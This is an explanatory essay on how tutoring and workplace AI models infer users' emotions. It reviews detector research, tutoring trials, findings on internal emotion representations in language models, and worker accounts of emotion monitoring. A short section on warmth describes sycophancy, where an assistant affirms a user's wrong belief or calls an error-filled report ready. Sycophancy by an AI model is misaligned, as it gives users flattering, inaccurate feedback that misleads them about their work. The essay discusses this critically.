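# How tutoring and workplace assistants should use inferences about a user's emotional state

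## How an assistant infers emotion and what it can do with the result

Schools and universities now give students conversational tutors, and many employers give staff an assistant that drafts documents and answers questions. Most of these products run on a large language model, a program trained on a very large amount of text to predict what comes next. Users get annoyed, discouraged and panicked about deadlines, and some of that shows in what they type or say. Emotion inference means concluding what a person feels from their text, voice, face, body or behaviour. Some people want assistants to infer emotions and adapt to them. Others would ban schools and employers from inferring emotions at all, and a third group would let an assistant respond to a feeling as long as nobody records or reports it.

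A pupil who has just entered a wrong algebra answer might write to a tutoring assistant, "I've tried this five times, I'm just stupid". An employee might write to a company-supplied assistant, "This is due at five and I can't take much more". Either message could be a passing complaint, or it could come from someone who needs more than help with the task.

### Emotion, affect and confidence

Researchers do not fully agree on what an emotion is, as D'Mello and Jensen acknowledge in *Emotional Learning Analytics*. They do report agreement that emotions emerge when a person's interactions with the environment trigger changes in the body, behaviour and subjective experience, and that the same emotion varies considerably from case to case. Anxiety a minute before a speech differs from anxiety the day before, and both differ from anxiety during a test. Some feelings, such as hunger, are not emotions,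 and researchers dispute whether confusion is one, so D'Mello and Jensen prefer the broader term "affective state", or "affect". Schuchert and Holz (2026), in *Aura*, instead use "emotion" only for the expression an observer can see and "affective state" for the hidden condition behind it. Emotion inference in the broad sense covers anger and sadness, but it must also cover borderline states such as confusion and boredom, which most classroom detectors are built to detect.

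*Dynamics of affective states during complex learning* (D'Mello and Graesser, 2012) proposes that engaged learners become confused when they reach an impasse, such as a contradiction or an obstacle. They become engaged again if they resolve it, but frustrated if they can't or if their goal is blocked, and frustration that lasts turns into boredom. On this account, the pupil with five failed attempts is probably past confusion. However, confusion and frustration are not sharply separated. *Emotions in Action* (Zambrano, Ocumpaugh and colleagues, 2026) describes a proposal to treat them as one family of overlapping states, "confrustion", because learners often feel them together and some kinds of frustration resemble confusion more than they resemble other kinds of frustration. A player stuck on a hard level of a game may be frustrated and still enjoying it.

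Distress is suffering serious enough that the person may need help beyond the task, and it includes signs of self-harm. An assistant can't tell from the words alone whether the employee's "I can't take much more" means distress or an irritating afternoon.

Unlike an emotion, confidence is a judgement about one's own knowledge. *Does Using None-of-the-Above (NOTA) Hurt Students’ Confidence?*, a study of test questions, treats confidence ratings as a person's beliefs about whether the current answer is right. People express confidence in numbers ("I'm 90% sure") or in words ("I'm pretty sure"), and *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty* explains that an observer can compare it with results. Somebody who expects to get nine questions right and gets six is overconfident. A person who reports sadness can also be more or less certain of it, but *The future of metacognition research* points out that there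 is no objective measure to check the report against, only its consistency with the person's other reports. A tutor can therefore discover that a pupil's confidence was misplaced by marking the work, but has no similar check for frustration. A pupil who says "I'm just stupid" is expressing hurt and also making a claim about ability that later answers may refute.

### The evidence

The user's wording is the most direct source of evidence about emotion. Expressed emotion is a feeling that the user states or plainly shows in the message, as in "I'm fed up with this". Both invented messages express emotion, since the pupil is plainly discouraged and the employee is plainly under pressure. An assistant would go well beyond what either of them wrote if it concluded that the pupil is about to give up on maths or that the employee is burning out.

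An assistant that hears speech can also use pitch, loudness and timing. UNC-ITSPOKE, a spoken physics tutor that D'Mello and Jensen describe, combined such features with the student's words to estimate certainty. It gave extra explanation when a student answered correctly but sounded unsure. Commercial voice models now respond to tone too. Google's *Advanced audio dialog and generation with Gemini 2.5* advertises a model for which the same words, spoken differently, can lead to very different conversations.

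Cameras record the user's face and body movements. In one study covered in D'Mello and Jensen's review, Bosch and colleagues filmed 137 middle and high school students playing a physics game in class. Software estimated 19 small facial movements, such as a raised brow or tightened lips, along with head position and body motion. Students fidget, turn away and sit in bad light, so the face-based detectors could produce a result in only 65% of cases. Adding data on what students did in the game raised that to 98%.

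Software can also infer emotion from the click log, without a camera. Pardos and colleagues sent trained observers into school computer labs to note whether each of 229 students seemed bored, frustrated, confused or absorbed while using a maths tutoring system called ASSISTments. They then trained software to predict the observers' notes from problem results, hint requests and response times. Hutt and colleagues instead collected 133,966 self-reports from students on the platform Algebra Nation and predicted them from activity in the preceding five minutes, such as pausing a video. Zambrano and colleagues used similar detectors that estimate a pupil's state every 20 seconds. Pauses, deletions and speed in typing can also provide clues. In the NOTA study, slow answers tended to go with low confidence, although slow typing may also be due to a bad keyboard.

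An emotion detector estimates either how a pupil would look to an observer or what the pupil would report feeling, depending on whether observers or pupils supplied its training labels. Neither type measures the feeling itself, and both make many mistakes. The choice of evidence also matters legally because European law has specific rules for inferences from biometric data, which is personal data produced by technical processing of characteristics such as face, voice or typing rhythm.

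### A label, or something the model picks up

The detectors above are classifiers, separate programs that turn evidence into a label, usually with a probability. Schuchert and Holz built a system called Aura that uses a webcam classifier to score the user's face for seven basic expressions, among them happiness, fear and anger. A second stage converts these scores into four states (engaged, confused, frustrated, bored) and smooths them so that a brief movement such as a blink isn't mistaken for an emotional state. Aura then keeps a running estimate of the user's state and chooses how to continue, for example with an analogy, a concrete example, simpler words or a summary. It can switch partway through an answer, at the end of a sentence. Vanacore, Closser and colleagues (2026) suggest a simpler approach for tutors in *The Path to Conversational AI Tutors*, which is to insert the detector's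 output into the instructions that the language model receives with the pupil's message.

The other route needs no classifier. A language model learns by predicting text that people wrote, and a frustrated customer writes differently from a satisfied one, so representing the writer's emotional state internally helps the model predict. *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026), a study by the AI company Anthropic of its model Claude Sonnet 4.5, offers this explanation. The researchers had the model write short stories about characters feeling each of 171 emotions, then averaged its internal activity over the stories for each emotion to get a characteristic pattern. The patterns also appeared when the model processed messages that named no emotion. In one test, a cheerful user reported taking Tylenol, and the pattern for "terrified"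 grew stronger when the researchers changed only the dose, from 1,000 to 8,000 milligrams.

The pattern in that test followed the danger of the situation even though the user was not terrified, which is a good reason not to treat a model's internal activity as a readout of the user's feelings. Sofroniew and colleagues found separate representations for the emotion of whoever is speaking and that of the other party, neither of them reserved for the user. They found no lasting internal record of anyone's state. The patterns track whatever emotion is relevant at that point in the text, and the model can recover earlier emotions from earlier parts of the conversation.

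Other work suggests that this is not limited to one model. *Emotions Where Art Thou* (Reichman, Avsian and Heck, 2025) found a stable internal structure for emotion across eight datasets in five languages. *Decoding Emotion in the Deep* (2025) reports that a small classifier trained on models' internal states identified the emotion in a user's utterance better than the models did when asked. The classifier had the advantage of being trained for the task, but the result still means that a model can hold more information about a user's emotion than its answers show.

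It is less clear how much of this should be called an emotion concept. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) reports a replication of the story experiment with newly written stories and a much simpler tool, a fixed list of numbers for each word that ignores context. Averaging those numbers identified the right emotion out of twelve 41–51% of the time, compared with about 8% for a uniform guess, even though the story writer had been told not to name the emotion. Much of the signal therefore comes from ordinary word associations. The replication did not examine Claude itself, and it does not overturn Anthropic's separate finding that artificially strengthening or weakening the patterns changes what the model writes. For a school or an employer, this question matters less than a practical one. An administrator can switch off a classifier but not a language model's sensitivity to "I'm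 just stupid", because that sensitivity comes with the ability to read the sentence.

Both routes produce a user model, the computer science term for whatever a system represents about the person it is talking to. It may be a stored profile, or it may exist only inside the language model while the conversation is being processed.

### Five things that can happen

Arguments about "emotion AI" often fail to distinguish five steps: inferring the emotion, changing the reply, storing the inference, passing it to someone else, and using it in a decision about the person. The two messages show how much these steps differ.

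| Step | The pupil: "I'm just stupid" | The employee: "I can't take much more" |
|---|---|---|
| Inferring | The tutor's software classes the pupil as frustrated and low in confidence. | The assistant's software classes the employee as under strain, possibly in distress. |
| Changing the reply | The tutor still marks the answer wrong, but acknowledges the effort and offers a smaller first step. | The assistant cuts the preamble, starts with what must be done by five, and asks whether the employee is all right. |
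| Storing | The platform adds "frustrated by algebra" to the pupil's profile. | The company's system saves a "stressed" tag with a name and a time. |
| Passing on | An alert appears on the teacher's screen. | A notice goes to the manager or to human resources. |
| Deciding | The school moves the pupil to a lower maths group, or pays for extra tuition. | The manager reassigns the work, or remembers the tag at promotion time. |

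An affect-sensitive response is a reply whose tone, pace or content changes because of the user's apparent emotion. For example, Affective AutoTutor, an experimental tutor described in D'Mello and Jensen's review, responded to mild boredom by saying that the material "can be kind of dull sometimes" and that it would help the student through it. A system can also infer and store an emotion without changing its reply. Vanacore and colleagues note that developers of older tutoring systems often logged the detectors' output for research but made little use of it in teaching. A tutor can instead soften its next sentence without storing a label for the emotion.

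Storage is harder to define than the table suggests, because a school that saves no emotion labels but keeps every click and chat can still produce the labels later. San Pedro and colleagues later ran emotion detectors on ASSISTments logs that 3,707 students had generated between 2004 and 2009, and found that the results predicted which students went on to enroll in college. A teacher can also draw conclusions without software by reading a message such as "I'm just stupid" in the chat log.

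Passing an inference on to someone else and using it to make a decision also have classroom precedents. Aslan and colleagues built a dashboard that told teachers in real time which students appeared bored, satisfied or confused. D'Mello and Jensen count early warnings of dropout among the most sought-after uses of educational data, and they cite work linking anxiety, confusion and frustration in online courses to dropping out. Hope was also linked to dropping out, so colleges should be cautious about acting on such signals.

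### Warmth and sycophancy

Changing the reply also carries a risk. *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) defines a model's warmth as the degree to which its outputs lead users to infer positive intent, by signalling friendliness, trustworthiness and sociability. In the paper's experiments, sycophancy means affirming a user's incorrect belief. The word is also used more broadly to mean telling users what they want to hear, even when it is inaccurate or against their interests.

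A warm reply can be accurate or sycophantic. If a pupil's first two lines are right, "That's still not right, but your first two lines are fine, so let's look at the third" is warm and accurate. "You basically had it!" is also warm, but it is sycophantic if the pupil wasn't close. An assistant that tells an employee a report full of errors is ready to send comforts them only until the errors are discovered.

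### Who gets to choose

The user is the person typing or speaking. The developer builds the model or the product around it, and the deployer is the school, university or employer that supplies the assistant. Only developers make some choices about emotion, such as how warm a model is trained to be. Other choices are settings. Google's *Live API capabilities guide*, for programmers who build voice applications, documents an option called affective dialog that adapts the model's style to the speaker's expression and tone. The programmer turns it on with a line of code, and the speaker can control it only if the programmer or the deployer provides a way to do so.

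A consumer who dislikes how a chatbot handles feelings can close the account and try another. A pupil has to use the tutor that the school bought, perhaps for work that counts towards a grade, and an employee may have no other approved tool. They can refuse in principle, but the pupil may then miss the exercise, and the employee may seem uncooperative to the person who sets their pay. Their agreement is therefore weak evidence of what they want. Schools and employers also have more power to act on an inference about a user than a consumer chatbot company does. For example, a school that wrongly concludes that a pupil is struggling can put that pupil in a lower maths group.

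## The case for adapting teaching and help to a user's emotions

Researchers who build emotion-aware tutors usually start from what human tutors do. The education news site The Hechinger Report describes studies in which tutors spent about half their time dealing with pupils' feelings about the work. Vanacore and colleagues attribute part of human tutoring's success to motivation, because students keep working when they feel capable, have some say in how they proceed and trust the tutor. In one study they cite, students who got on better with a peer tutor completed more problems.

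On this view, feelings matter to learning because they change how people think. In *I Feel Your Pain*, a review of six emotion-sensitive teaching systems, D'Mello, Blanchard and colleagues give the example of an anxious student, who may do badly because worries about failing take up working memory that the problem needs. They also note that tutoring software levelled off after its early successes, and suggest this may be partly because designers modelled what students knew and largely ignored how they felt.

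Unpleasant feelings are also common during study. D'Mello, Lehman and Graesser (2011), in *A Motivationally Supportive Affect-Sensitive AutoTutor*, averaged five studies of students using AutoTutor, a program that teaches subjects such as physics and computer literacy through conversation. Students were bored in 18% of observations, confused in 17%, frustrated in 13% and engaged in 24%. Other studies found that anger, fear and sadness were comparatively rare in learning sessions. Recognising boredom and confusion is therefore more useful to a tutor than recognising the basic emotions that face-reading software usually reports.

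### Why timing matters

In D'Mello and Graesser's model, an obstacle turns engagement into confusion, which leads either back to engagement or on to frustration and then boredom. They tested the model in two studies in which people worked with a computer tutor for 32–35 minutes. Afterwards, the researchers reconstructed each person's feelings at about 110 points in the session. People moved back and forth between engagement and confusion, between confusion and frustration, and between frustration and boredom, as the model predicted. Later studies of the same transitions have had mixed results, so the model is more useful for identifying which transitions can happen than for predicting when they will.

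On this model, the label "confused" can describe both a student who is about to solve the problem and one who is about to give up. A tutor that steps in at the first sign of confusion interrupts the first student, but if it waits too long, the second becomes bored. *Better to be frustrated than bored* (Baker, D'Mello and colleagues, 2010) compared a dialogue tutor, a problem-solving game and a problem-solving tutor, and found that boredom was very persistent in all three and was associated with poorer learning.

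D'Mello and colleagues expect confusion to have little or no effect on learning if a student resolves it at once, and to do harm if it never ends. The best time to help would then be when confusion has lasted a while without progress, or when frustration has just begun. How long that takes probably varies from student to student. Newer models described in *The Half-Life of Epistemic Emotions* suggest that motivation may affect how much difficulty a person tolerates.

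The cause of a feeling matters as well as its timing. A student may be bored because the work is too easy, too hard, or seems pointless. Explaining why maths is useful might help a student who finds it pointless, but it can make things worse for one who is lost. D'Mello and colleagues cite a study in which Durik and Harackiewicz told students how maths was relevant to their lives. Students with low competence ended up valuing maths less, because they found the message threatening. If a detector outputs only "bored", the tutor has to guess why. With the pupil who has failed five attempts, the tutor can learn more about the cause from the attempts than from the discouraged tone.

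### From a detected state to a reply

Affective AutoTutor, the emotion-sensitive version of AutoTutor, shows the full sequence from detection to reply. D'Mello, Lehman and Graesser gave it five inputs at every turn:

- the student's current emotional state, as estimated from the conversation, face and posture;
- the detector's confidence in that estimate;
- the previous state;
- the student's general ability so far;
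- the quality of the latest answer.

Hand-written rules turn these inputs into a reply with three parts. The tutor first comments on the answer, while its animated face smiles and nods or frowns and shakes its head to match. If the student seems bored, confused or frustrated, the tutor then says something about that. Finally, it makes its next teaching move, such as a hint or a question. For example, if a student who has done well so far gives a weak answer and seems bored, having seemed frustrated a moment earlier, the tutor might say that the topic is perhaps "getting old" and offer to help finish it so they can try something new.

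The second part always blames the difficulty on the material or the tutor, never on the student. The designers took this policy from attribution theory, which concerns how people explain their successes and failures. A pupil who writes "I'm just stupid" has attributed five failures to a lack of ability. A tutor following the policy would reply that this kind of equation confuses a lot of people, which gives the pupil a different explanation and a reason to try again.

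Emotion had no influence on the third part. The hints and questions, like the verdict on the answer, depended only on what the student seemed to know. The designers regarded this as a limitation and wanted later versions to adapt the teaching too, for example by giving a frustrated student more direct corrections or a bored student a simulation or a challenge. One advantage was that an error in detecting emotion could produce an odd remark but could not change the verdict or the hint.

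*MathBuddy* (Kar, Böss and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea to a tutor built on a large language model. One classifier labels the student's latest message as engaged, bored or neutral, and another classifies the student's facial expressions from a webcam. The system combines the expressions detected since the previous message, giving more weight to longer and more recent ones (the weight halves every 120 seconds). It then reduces each classifier's result to "positive", "neutral" or "negative". A positive or negative result overrides a neutral one, and if the two conflict, the system uses the one with higher confidence.

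The system inserts this label into the language model's instructions, along with a rule for using it. The model should motivate a student whose emotion is negative and challenge one whose emotion is positive. The paper is inconsistent about whether the model should motivate or challenge neutral students. Whether it motivates or challenges, the model must ask questions that guide the student towards the answer.

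Kar and colleagues also tested how much the label and the rule each contributed. They scored replies by how often a separate AI model preferred them to a reference reply from an existing set of tutoring conversations. A small language model won 28% of these comparisons without emotion information, 21% with the emotion label alone, and 37% with both the label and the rule. With a longer set of instructions, the figures were 33%, 12% and 35%. At least for this small model, the emotion label made replies worse unless it came with a rule for how to respond to the emotion.

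MathBuddy's rule is cruder than the earlier research recommends. D'Mello and colleagues advise against sorting students by whether they feel good or bad, since frustration and boredom are both unpleasant but need different responses. MathBuddy puts them, and confusion, in one category. A student who is bored because the problems are too easy would get encouragement when a harder problem would be more useful. A capable language model may correct for this by reading the conversation, but then the label adds little.

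### Adapting to confidence

A student's answer can be correct or incorrect, and the student can be certain or uncertain about it, which gives four cases. The table shows how UNC-ITSPOKE, the version of the physics tutor ITSPOKE that adapts to uncertainty, handles each one.

| | The student sounds sure | The student sounds unsure |
|---|---|---|
| The answer is right | The tutor confirms it and moves on. | The tutor confirms it, then gives the explanation it would have given after a wrong answer. |
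| The answer is wrong | The tutor says so and teaches the point again. The student may have a misconception without suspecting it. | The tutor says so and teaches the point again. The student probably suspects a gap already. |

A tutor that only marks answers would treat an uncertain right answer the same as a confident one. Litman and Forbes-Riley (2014), in *Evaluating a Spoken Dialogue System that Detects and Adapts to User Affective States*, give an example of a tutor that responds to the uncertainty. The tutor asks which forces act on a man after he releases his keys, and the student answers "gravity???". The tutor confirms this but adds that gravity is the only force acting on him, that another name for it is his weight, and that it is always present in the earth's gravitational field. The student might have guessed, and the extra explanation takes only a few seconds.

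The idea came from recordings of earlier ITSPOKE sessions that Forbes-Riley and Litman analysed before their first experiment, as *Student Uncertainty* reports. How often students were right or wrong did not correlate significantly with how much they learned. But students who gave more wrong answers with confidence learned less, with a correlation of −0.40 on a scale from −1 to 1. Students who gave more right answers without confidence also tended to learn less (−0.37), though this correlation fell short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

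Correlations like these can't show that responding to uncertainty helps, so Forbes-Riley and Litman ran an experiment with 60 students. To avoid detector errors, a hidden person listened to every answer and judged whether the student sounded unsure. One group got the extra teaching after answers that were right but unsure. A second group never got it after a right answer, and a third got it after a random 15% of right answers, to check whether any benefit came just from more teaching. All three groups learned, but none learned significantly more than the others. The researchers suspected that one physics problem, lasting 20–25 minutes, was too little.

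A larger experiment had a better result. In *Designing and evaluating a wizarded uncertainty-adaptive spoken dialogue tutoring system*, Forbes-Riley and Litman (2011) again used a hidden listener and tested two ways of responding to uncertainty, one more complex than the other. They reported that responding to uncertainty significantly improved learning, and believed they were the first to show this. However, when they divided the students by gender, only one of the two methods increased learning, and only among women. Another analysis of the same data, *A user modeling-based performance analysis of a wizarded uncertainty-adaptive dialogue system corpus* (Forbes-Riley and Litman, 2009), found that students with less expertise learned most from one adaptive version but preferred the other.

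Schools can't give every pupil a hidden listener, so automatic versions matter more in practice. Forbes-Riley and Litman (2011) tested one with 72 students in *Benefits and challenges of real-time uncertainty detection and adaptation*. Students with the adaptive tutor learned slightly more than the others, but the difference was significant only for some of them. Because the detector made errors, the tutor gave extra explanations less often than it should have. When the tutor correctly recognised uncertainty and responded, students' immediate performance improved.

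The tutor in the 2014 experiment also detected disengagement. After a disengaged answer, it gave a short tip and either a progress chart or an easy fill-in question. Sixty-seven college students took a physics test, worked through five problems and took an equivalent test. With neither adaptation, students closed 46.6% of the gap between their first score and full marks. Those whose tutor adapted to disengagement closed 51.4%, and those whose tutor adapted to both disengagement and uncertainty closed 53.2%. These differences could easily be due to chance (p = 0.62).

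Men gained significantly from the disengagement responses, closing 62.2% of the gap compared with 38.7% for men using the ordinary tutor. Women showed no significant difference, and their average was highest with the ordinary tutor. This roughly reverses the earlier result, in which women benefited. The groups of men contained only 7 to 11 people, so the pattern may well be noise and doesn't justify giving male and female students different tutors. Together, the experiments suggest that responding to uncertainty can help when the tutor identifies it correctly, but they offer much less support for relying on an automatic detector.

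### Other trials that measured learning

The trial of Affective AutoTutor is probably the clearest evidence that automatic emotion detection can lead to more learning. The researchers randomly assigned 84 learners to the emotion-sensitive tutor or the ordinary one. Each learner had two 30-minute sessions on different topics in computer literacy, with tests before and after that required reasoning. The researchers measured the proportional learning gain:

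(score after − score before) ÷ (1 − score before)

A student who goes from 40% to 70% has a gain of 0.5, because they have learned half of what they were missing.

D'Mello, Lehman and Graesser divided the learners into a lower and an upper half by their scores on the first test. In the second session, the lower half learned more from the emotion-sensitive tutor than from the ordinary one, with a difference in averages of about 0.7 standard deviations (d = 0.713). If the scores followed a bell curve, the average student in this half with the emotion-sensitive tutor would have done better than about three quarters of those with the ordinary tutor. Those with the emotion-sensitive tutor also did better on related topics that the tutor had not covered.

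Students saw no such benefit in the first session, and those who started with more knowledge never benefited. In some conditions the emotional support made them do worse. The researchers advised, "do not be supportive until the students need support", and suggested giving weaker students an unemotional tutor until problems appear. They thought stronger students might find the sympathy irritating.

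An effect of 0.7 is large for a tutor that differed only in its emotional behaviour, but it should carry less weight than the number alone suggests. It comes from half of a small sample, with roughly 20 of these students per tutor, and appeared in one of four combinations of session and prior knowledge in a trial that lasted an hour. The result gives schools a good reason to run a larger trial with struggling students, and a reason to avoid tutors that sympathise with everyone by default.

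D'Mello and colleagues' review includes several other trials, with mixed results:

- An eye-tracking tutor told students to look back at the screen when their attention drifted, then repeated what they had missed. All 48 learners used it and an ordinary version. They did better on deep reasoning questions with the eye-tracking version, though learners with low scholastic aptitude learned somewhat less overall.
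- A learning companion copied children's expressions and posture and offered encouragement. With 61 children aged 11 to 13, the researchers found no significant overall differences in outcomes such as perseverance and frustration.
- Another tutor inferred students' emotions from how long they took and how many steps they used, then sent motivational messages. The 80 learners preferred it but learned no more.

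The same review describes a successful intervention that needed no emotion detection. Strain and D'Mello asked 93 people to study the US Constitution for 45 minutes. They told one group to imagine they were applying for a copy-editing job and had to check the document for mistakes. This group felt less confused and frustrated than the control group and learned significantly more. It also outperformed a group that looked for mistakes without imagining the job, so the benefit came from seeing the task differently. A follow-up with 138 people also found benefits. Giving every student a better reason to do the task may therefore provide some of the benefits expected from emotion-aware teaching.

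Newer tutors can converse much better than these systems could, but trials of their emotional features have not consistently found more learning. *Decoding Student Minds* (2025) cites a study by Liu and colleagues in which combining emotional support with help on the material improved both learning and well-being. Rief, Hladký and colleagues (2026), in *Conversational AI meets mindfulness*, found no such gain in a classroom study of "Matt", an algebra tutor for seventh graders. They compared a version that offered only maths help with one that added breathing exercises, mindful chats, and hints and feedback in a mindful style. Students rated the mindful version as significantly warmer and more supportive. The groups did not differ significantly in maths learning or maths anxiety, and the mindful group completed fewer problem-solving steps and asked for fewer hints.

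Outside disruptions left Rief and colleagues with only 42 students to analyse, so they could easily have missed a modest benefit. Still, although the students clearly noticed the added warmth, neither outcome it was meant to improve changed detectably.

### Ratings and simulated students

Much of the recent work measures whether people like the replies, or whether judges find them empathetic. The MathBuddy user study is an example, although it was meant to measure learning. Thirty people aged 15 to 55 each solved one geometry problem and one probability problem, in sessions of up to ten minutes. The tutor used their detected emotions in one session and ignored them in the other. Participants generally rated the emotion-aware session higher, and their positive facial expressions lasted longer in it, at 1.14 seconds on average compared with 0.93. Of the three kinds of expression tested, only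 positive expressions differed significantly, and only barely (p = 0.046).

These results don't support Kar and colleagues' claim that empathetic responses enhance learning. Participants took knowledge tests before and after the sessions, but the paper doesn't report the results. The 23-point improvement emphasised in its summary is again in how often an AI judge preferred the tutor's replies, which rose from 59% to 82% for the strongest model with one set of instructions. With a longer set of teaching instructions, the same model scored 46% both with and without emotion information.

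*Facial-Expression-Aware Prompting for Empathetic LLM Tutoring* (Feng, Fleig and colleagues, 2026) tested AI tutors in 960 conversations with a student played by a language model. The simulated student usually said nothing and chose a video of a real person posing an expression. Software measured the facial movements and turned them into a phrase such as "moderately smiles", which the researchers added to the tutor's instructions. In another version, they gave the tutor the video frame with the strongest expression. Five people and an AI judge compared the replies with those of tutors that saw no face or a random frame. They found the expression-aware replies more responsive to the student's face and no worse as teaching.

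The judges had to say which reply showed more awareness of the facial expression, so the tutor with a description of the face was likely to win. The experiment is a useful check that current models can use such descriptions without retraining. It doesn't show whether a 14-year-old would learn more, or would want a tutor to comment on their frown. Feng and colleagues call for tests with real students and measures of learning.

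In *Micro-Level AI Feedback Features and Student Responses in Consecutive LLM Tutoring Interactions*, Sharmin, Abrar and colleagues (2026) studied real students, using logs from a university course in which students asked a language model for programming help. An AI labelling system found 1,718 cases, from 152 students, in which a student was still confused after a reply and then sent another message. The researchers compared the tutor's response to the confusion with that next message.

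Encouragement or acknowledgement of difficulty made no detectable difference to whether the student then showed signs of understanding. The odds ratio was 1.03, where 1 means no association, and the data were compatible with values from 0.63 to 1.67. Students showed understanding after 21% of replies that contained concrete examples or comparisons, compared with 11% of replies that did not. Each additional 100 words in a reply was associated with about 20% lower odds of understanding. The replies were not randomly assigned, and harder questions may have led to both longer replies and more confusion. Moving on to a new topic also counted as a sign of understanding, although some of those students may have given up.

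Encouragement can still be worthwhile despite these results, since it may affect whether a student comes back. Sharmin and colleagues describe an earlier study in which praise and encouragement reduced students' anger and demotivation without necessarily improving their work. Students may reasonably want this relief for its own sake. But a developer who wants to help a confused student understand should probably work on a short, concrete example before sympathy.

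### Whether comfort removes useful difficulty

People often learn by struggling, and a tutor that tries to end every unpleasant feeling may end the struggle too. Some of the best evidence for this objection comes from researchers who built emotion-sensitive tutors. In two experiments, with 63 and 76 learners, they deliberately confused people using an educational game about scientific methods. Two animated characters, a tutor and a fellow student, discussed a flawed study. In some conversations, one character contradicted the other by saying something false, and the learner had to say who was right.

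The contradictions increased confusion. Learners who were confused by them did substantially better on later tests, including tests that applied the ideas to new cases, but the contradictions had no effect on learning when they did not confuse the learner. The researchers could not assign confusion, so the confused learners may have done better simply because they were paying more attention, which would also have helped them notice the contradictions. *Confusion can be beneficial for learning*, the 2014 paper on this work, limits the benefit to confusion that is appropriately induced, regulated and resolved.

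D'Mello and colleagues call confusion productive when it concerns the material, the learner is actively trying to resolve it and able to do so, and help is available when needed. Lehman, D'Mello and Graesser add that students benefit from the effort of working through confusion, not from merely feeling confused. Students who lack the motivation, ability or help to work through it are unlikely to learn. Lehman (2014), in *Interventions to Regulate Confusion during Learning*, likewise describes confusion as an opportunity that learners can't always use on their own.

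This gives supporters of emotion-aware tutoring a good answer to the objection. A tutor can let a student stay confused and needs only to notice when the confusion has stopped being productive. It can also comfort a student without making the problem easier. Affective AutoTutor encouraged students and gave them the same kinds of hints as before, and MathBuddy's instructions require guiding questions whatever the student's mood. Giving a smaller first step to the pupil with five failed attempts does remove some difficulty, but the failures suggest that the pupil was no longer benefiting from it.

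However, the answer also weakens the case for emotion detection, because whether a student can resolve their confusion depends mostly on what they know and whether their attempts are getting closer, and a tutor can see both in the work. The detected emotion adds a clue about whether the student is about to give up. Switching to an easier problem because of frustration alone would be a mistake, since a frustrated student who is nearly finished would lose the chance to solve the current one. The AutoTutor trial supports this caution, since students who knew more gained nothing from sympathy. Softening the verdict on a wrong answer because the student is distressed would be a different mistake, since it would make the feedback less accurate as well as the work less demanding.

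### Frustration with a workplace assistant

The argument for workplace assistants is simpler, because an employee usually wants the work finished and doesn't want to struggle with it. If someone asks for a sales table by region and then writes "no, STILL wrong", their irritation is evidence that the last answer failed. A good assistant would check the table again, ask which part is wrong if it can't tell, and try a different method. An assistant that missed the irritation might repeat the same answer with more explanation. Since the inference here is mainly about the assistant's own performance, nobody needs to store it under the employee's name.

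The evidence for this argument is mostly indirect. When Forbes-Riley and Litman labelled emotions in their tutoring recordings, they found that uncertainty was typically about physics, whereas other states often also concerned the tutoring process, such as frustration with the system's speech recognition errors. This supports the idea that frustration can indicate a fault in the software, but the finding comes from students talking to a physics tutor. The tutoring trials also measured what students knew afterwards, which is weak evidence of whether an office worker would get a correct spreadsheet sooner.

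Sharmin and colleagues' data may be closer to workplace use, since programming help resembles a lot of office work. After the tutor responded to a confused message, the student's next message showed the same confusion in 26% of cases. If the link with answer length holds at work, the usual apology followed by a longer answer is a bad way to respond to an annoyed user. The researchers identified confusion partly by looking for students who repeated or rephrased a question. An assistant could do the same, and would often detect a failed answer without inferring an emotion.

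Frustration can also mislead an assistant about its own work. An employee who writes "This is due at five and I can't take much more" may be happy with the last draft and angry about the deadline. Rewriting the draft would then waste time the employee doesn't have. Asking briefly what still needs fixing would show whether the draft is the problem, and the question would be sensible even if the assistant had misread the mood.

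## The case against emotion inference by schools and employers

Opponents of emotion inference argue that schools and employers shouldn't infer people's feelings at all, even with good software and good intentions, because a school decides who passes and an employer decides who gets promoted or laid off. Their objection covers even an assistant that helps an employee by noticing their irritation and checking its spreadsheet again. Unions have had particular success with this argument. In September 2026 California's governor signed a bill banning employers from using AI surveillance to infer workers' emotional states, as the California Federation of Labor Unions (2026), one of its sponsors, announced.

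### Harm from wrong inferences and from right ones

The argument is that a school or employer will misjudge a person if the software gets their emotion wrong, and can use that information against them if the software gets it right. Greater accuracy reduces the first harm but increases the second, so developers can't answer the objection just by improving the software.

*Emotion AI at Work* (Roemmich, Schaub and Andalibi, 2023) gives examples of both harms from 2021 interviews with 15 US workers. Six knew their employer used software to infer their emotions. The researchers asked the other nine to imagine this kind of software being added to existing monitoring at their jobs, such as security cameras.

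One of the nine, a team leader in manufacturing, said people often read her face as stoic or upset when she was happy, and she expected software to do the same. She said inaccurate inferences were "probably" her biggest fear. An insurance claims adjuster worried that software might correctly detect that he was upset after bad news about a relative, and that his employer might wrongly assume the cause was work. Researchers dispute how much a face or voice reveals about emotion, but even a perfect detector would not prevent the employer's mistake.

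Correct inferences worried people too. One teacher's employer analysed her face and voice during remote lessons as part of her performance metrics. She feared that her expression would reveal a disagreement with an automated lesson plan that she had chosen not to voice. She said the employer used the results to "coach" teachers on how they should feel about their lessons, and warned that they might not be rehired. A call-centre worker described a colleague whose performance review included emotion tracking from video. The review suggested that the colleague was dissatisfied, and managers began to doubt whether the colleague was "up to the role". The inference may well have been correct, but many people do a job well without enjoying it.

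A healthcare aide told the researchers about a colleague who had not told their employer she was pregnant. After the monitoring software picked up negative emotions, the employer complained that the colleague wasn't warm enough with patients. She felt forced to reveal the pregnancy to explain her mood. The employer then told her to improve or quit, and she eventually left. This account is second-hand, and the employer might tell it differently. If it is accurate, the software was right about her mood, so a more accurate detector would not have saved her job.

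Correct inferences don't always lead to harm. An employer that learns someone is overwhelmed can reduce their workload, and a teacher who learns that a pupil is discouraged can help. Opponents would reply that the worker or pupil has no say in whether the inference is used to help or harm them, and that the manager who reduces the workload this year may be choosing people for redundancy next year. The risk therefore depends heavily on the organisation's power over the person, and the same inference would do much less damage if it reached only people with no control over that person's pay or grades.

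### Consent when refusal is costly

Workers may not have a real choice about emotion monitoring. Only one of the six monitored interviewees said that their employer had asked for consent. His call centre wanted to monitor staff emotions through webcams. He said everyone had to sign the form to keep their job, and that a coworker who didn't sign had to leave.

A signature given under pressure from an employer is weak evidence of what the employee wants. Pupils can face similar pressure, since refusing an emotion-aware tutor may mean asking for a different exercise in front of the class. Withdrawing consent later is also difficult, because a pupil who agrees in September and switches the camera off during a bad week in March gives the school a hint about how they feel.

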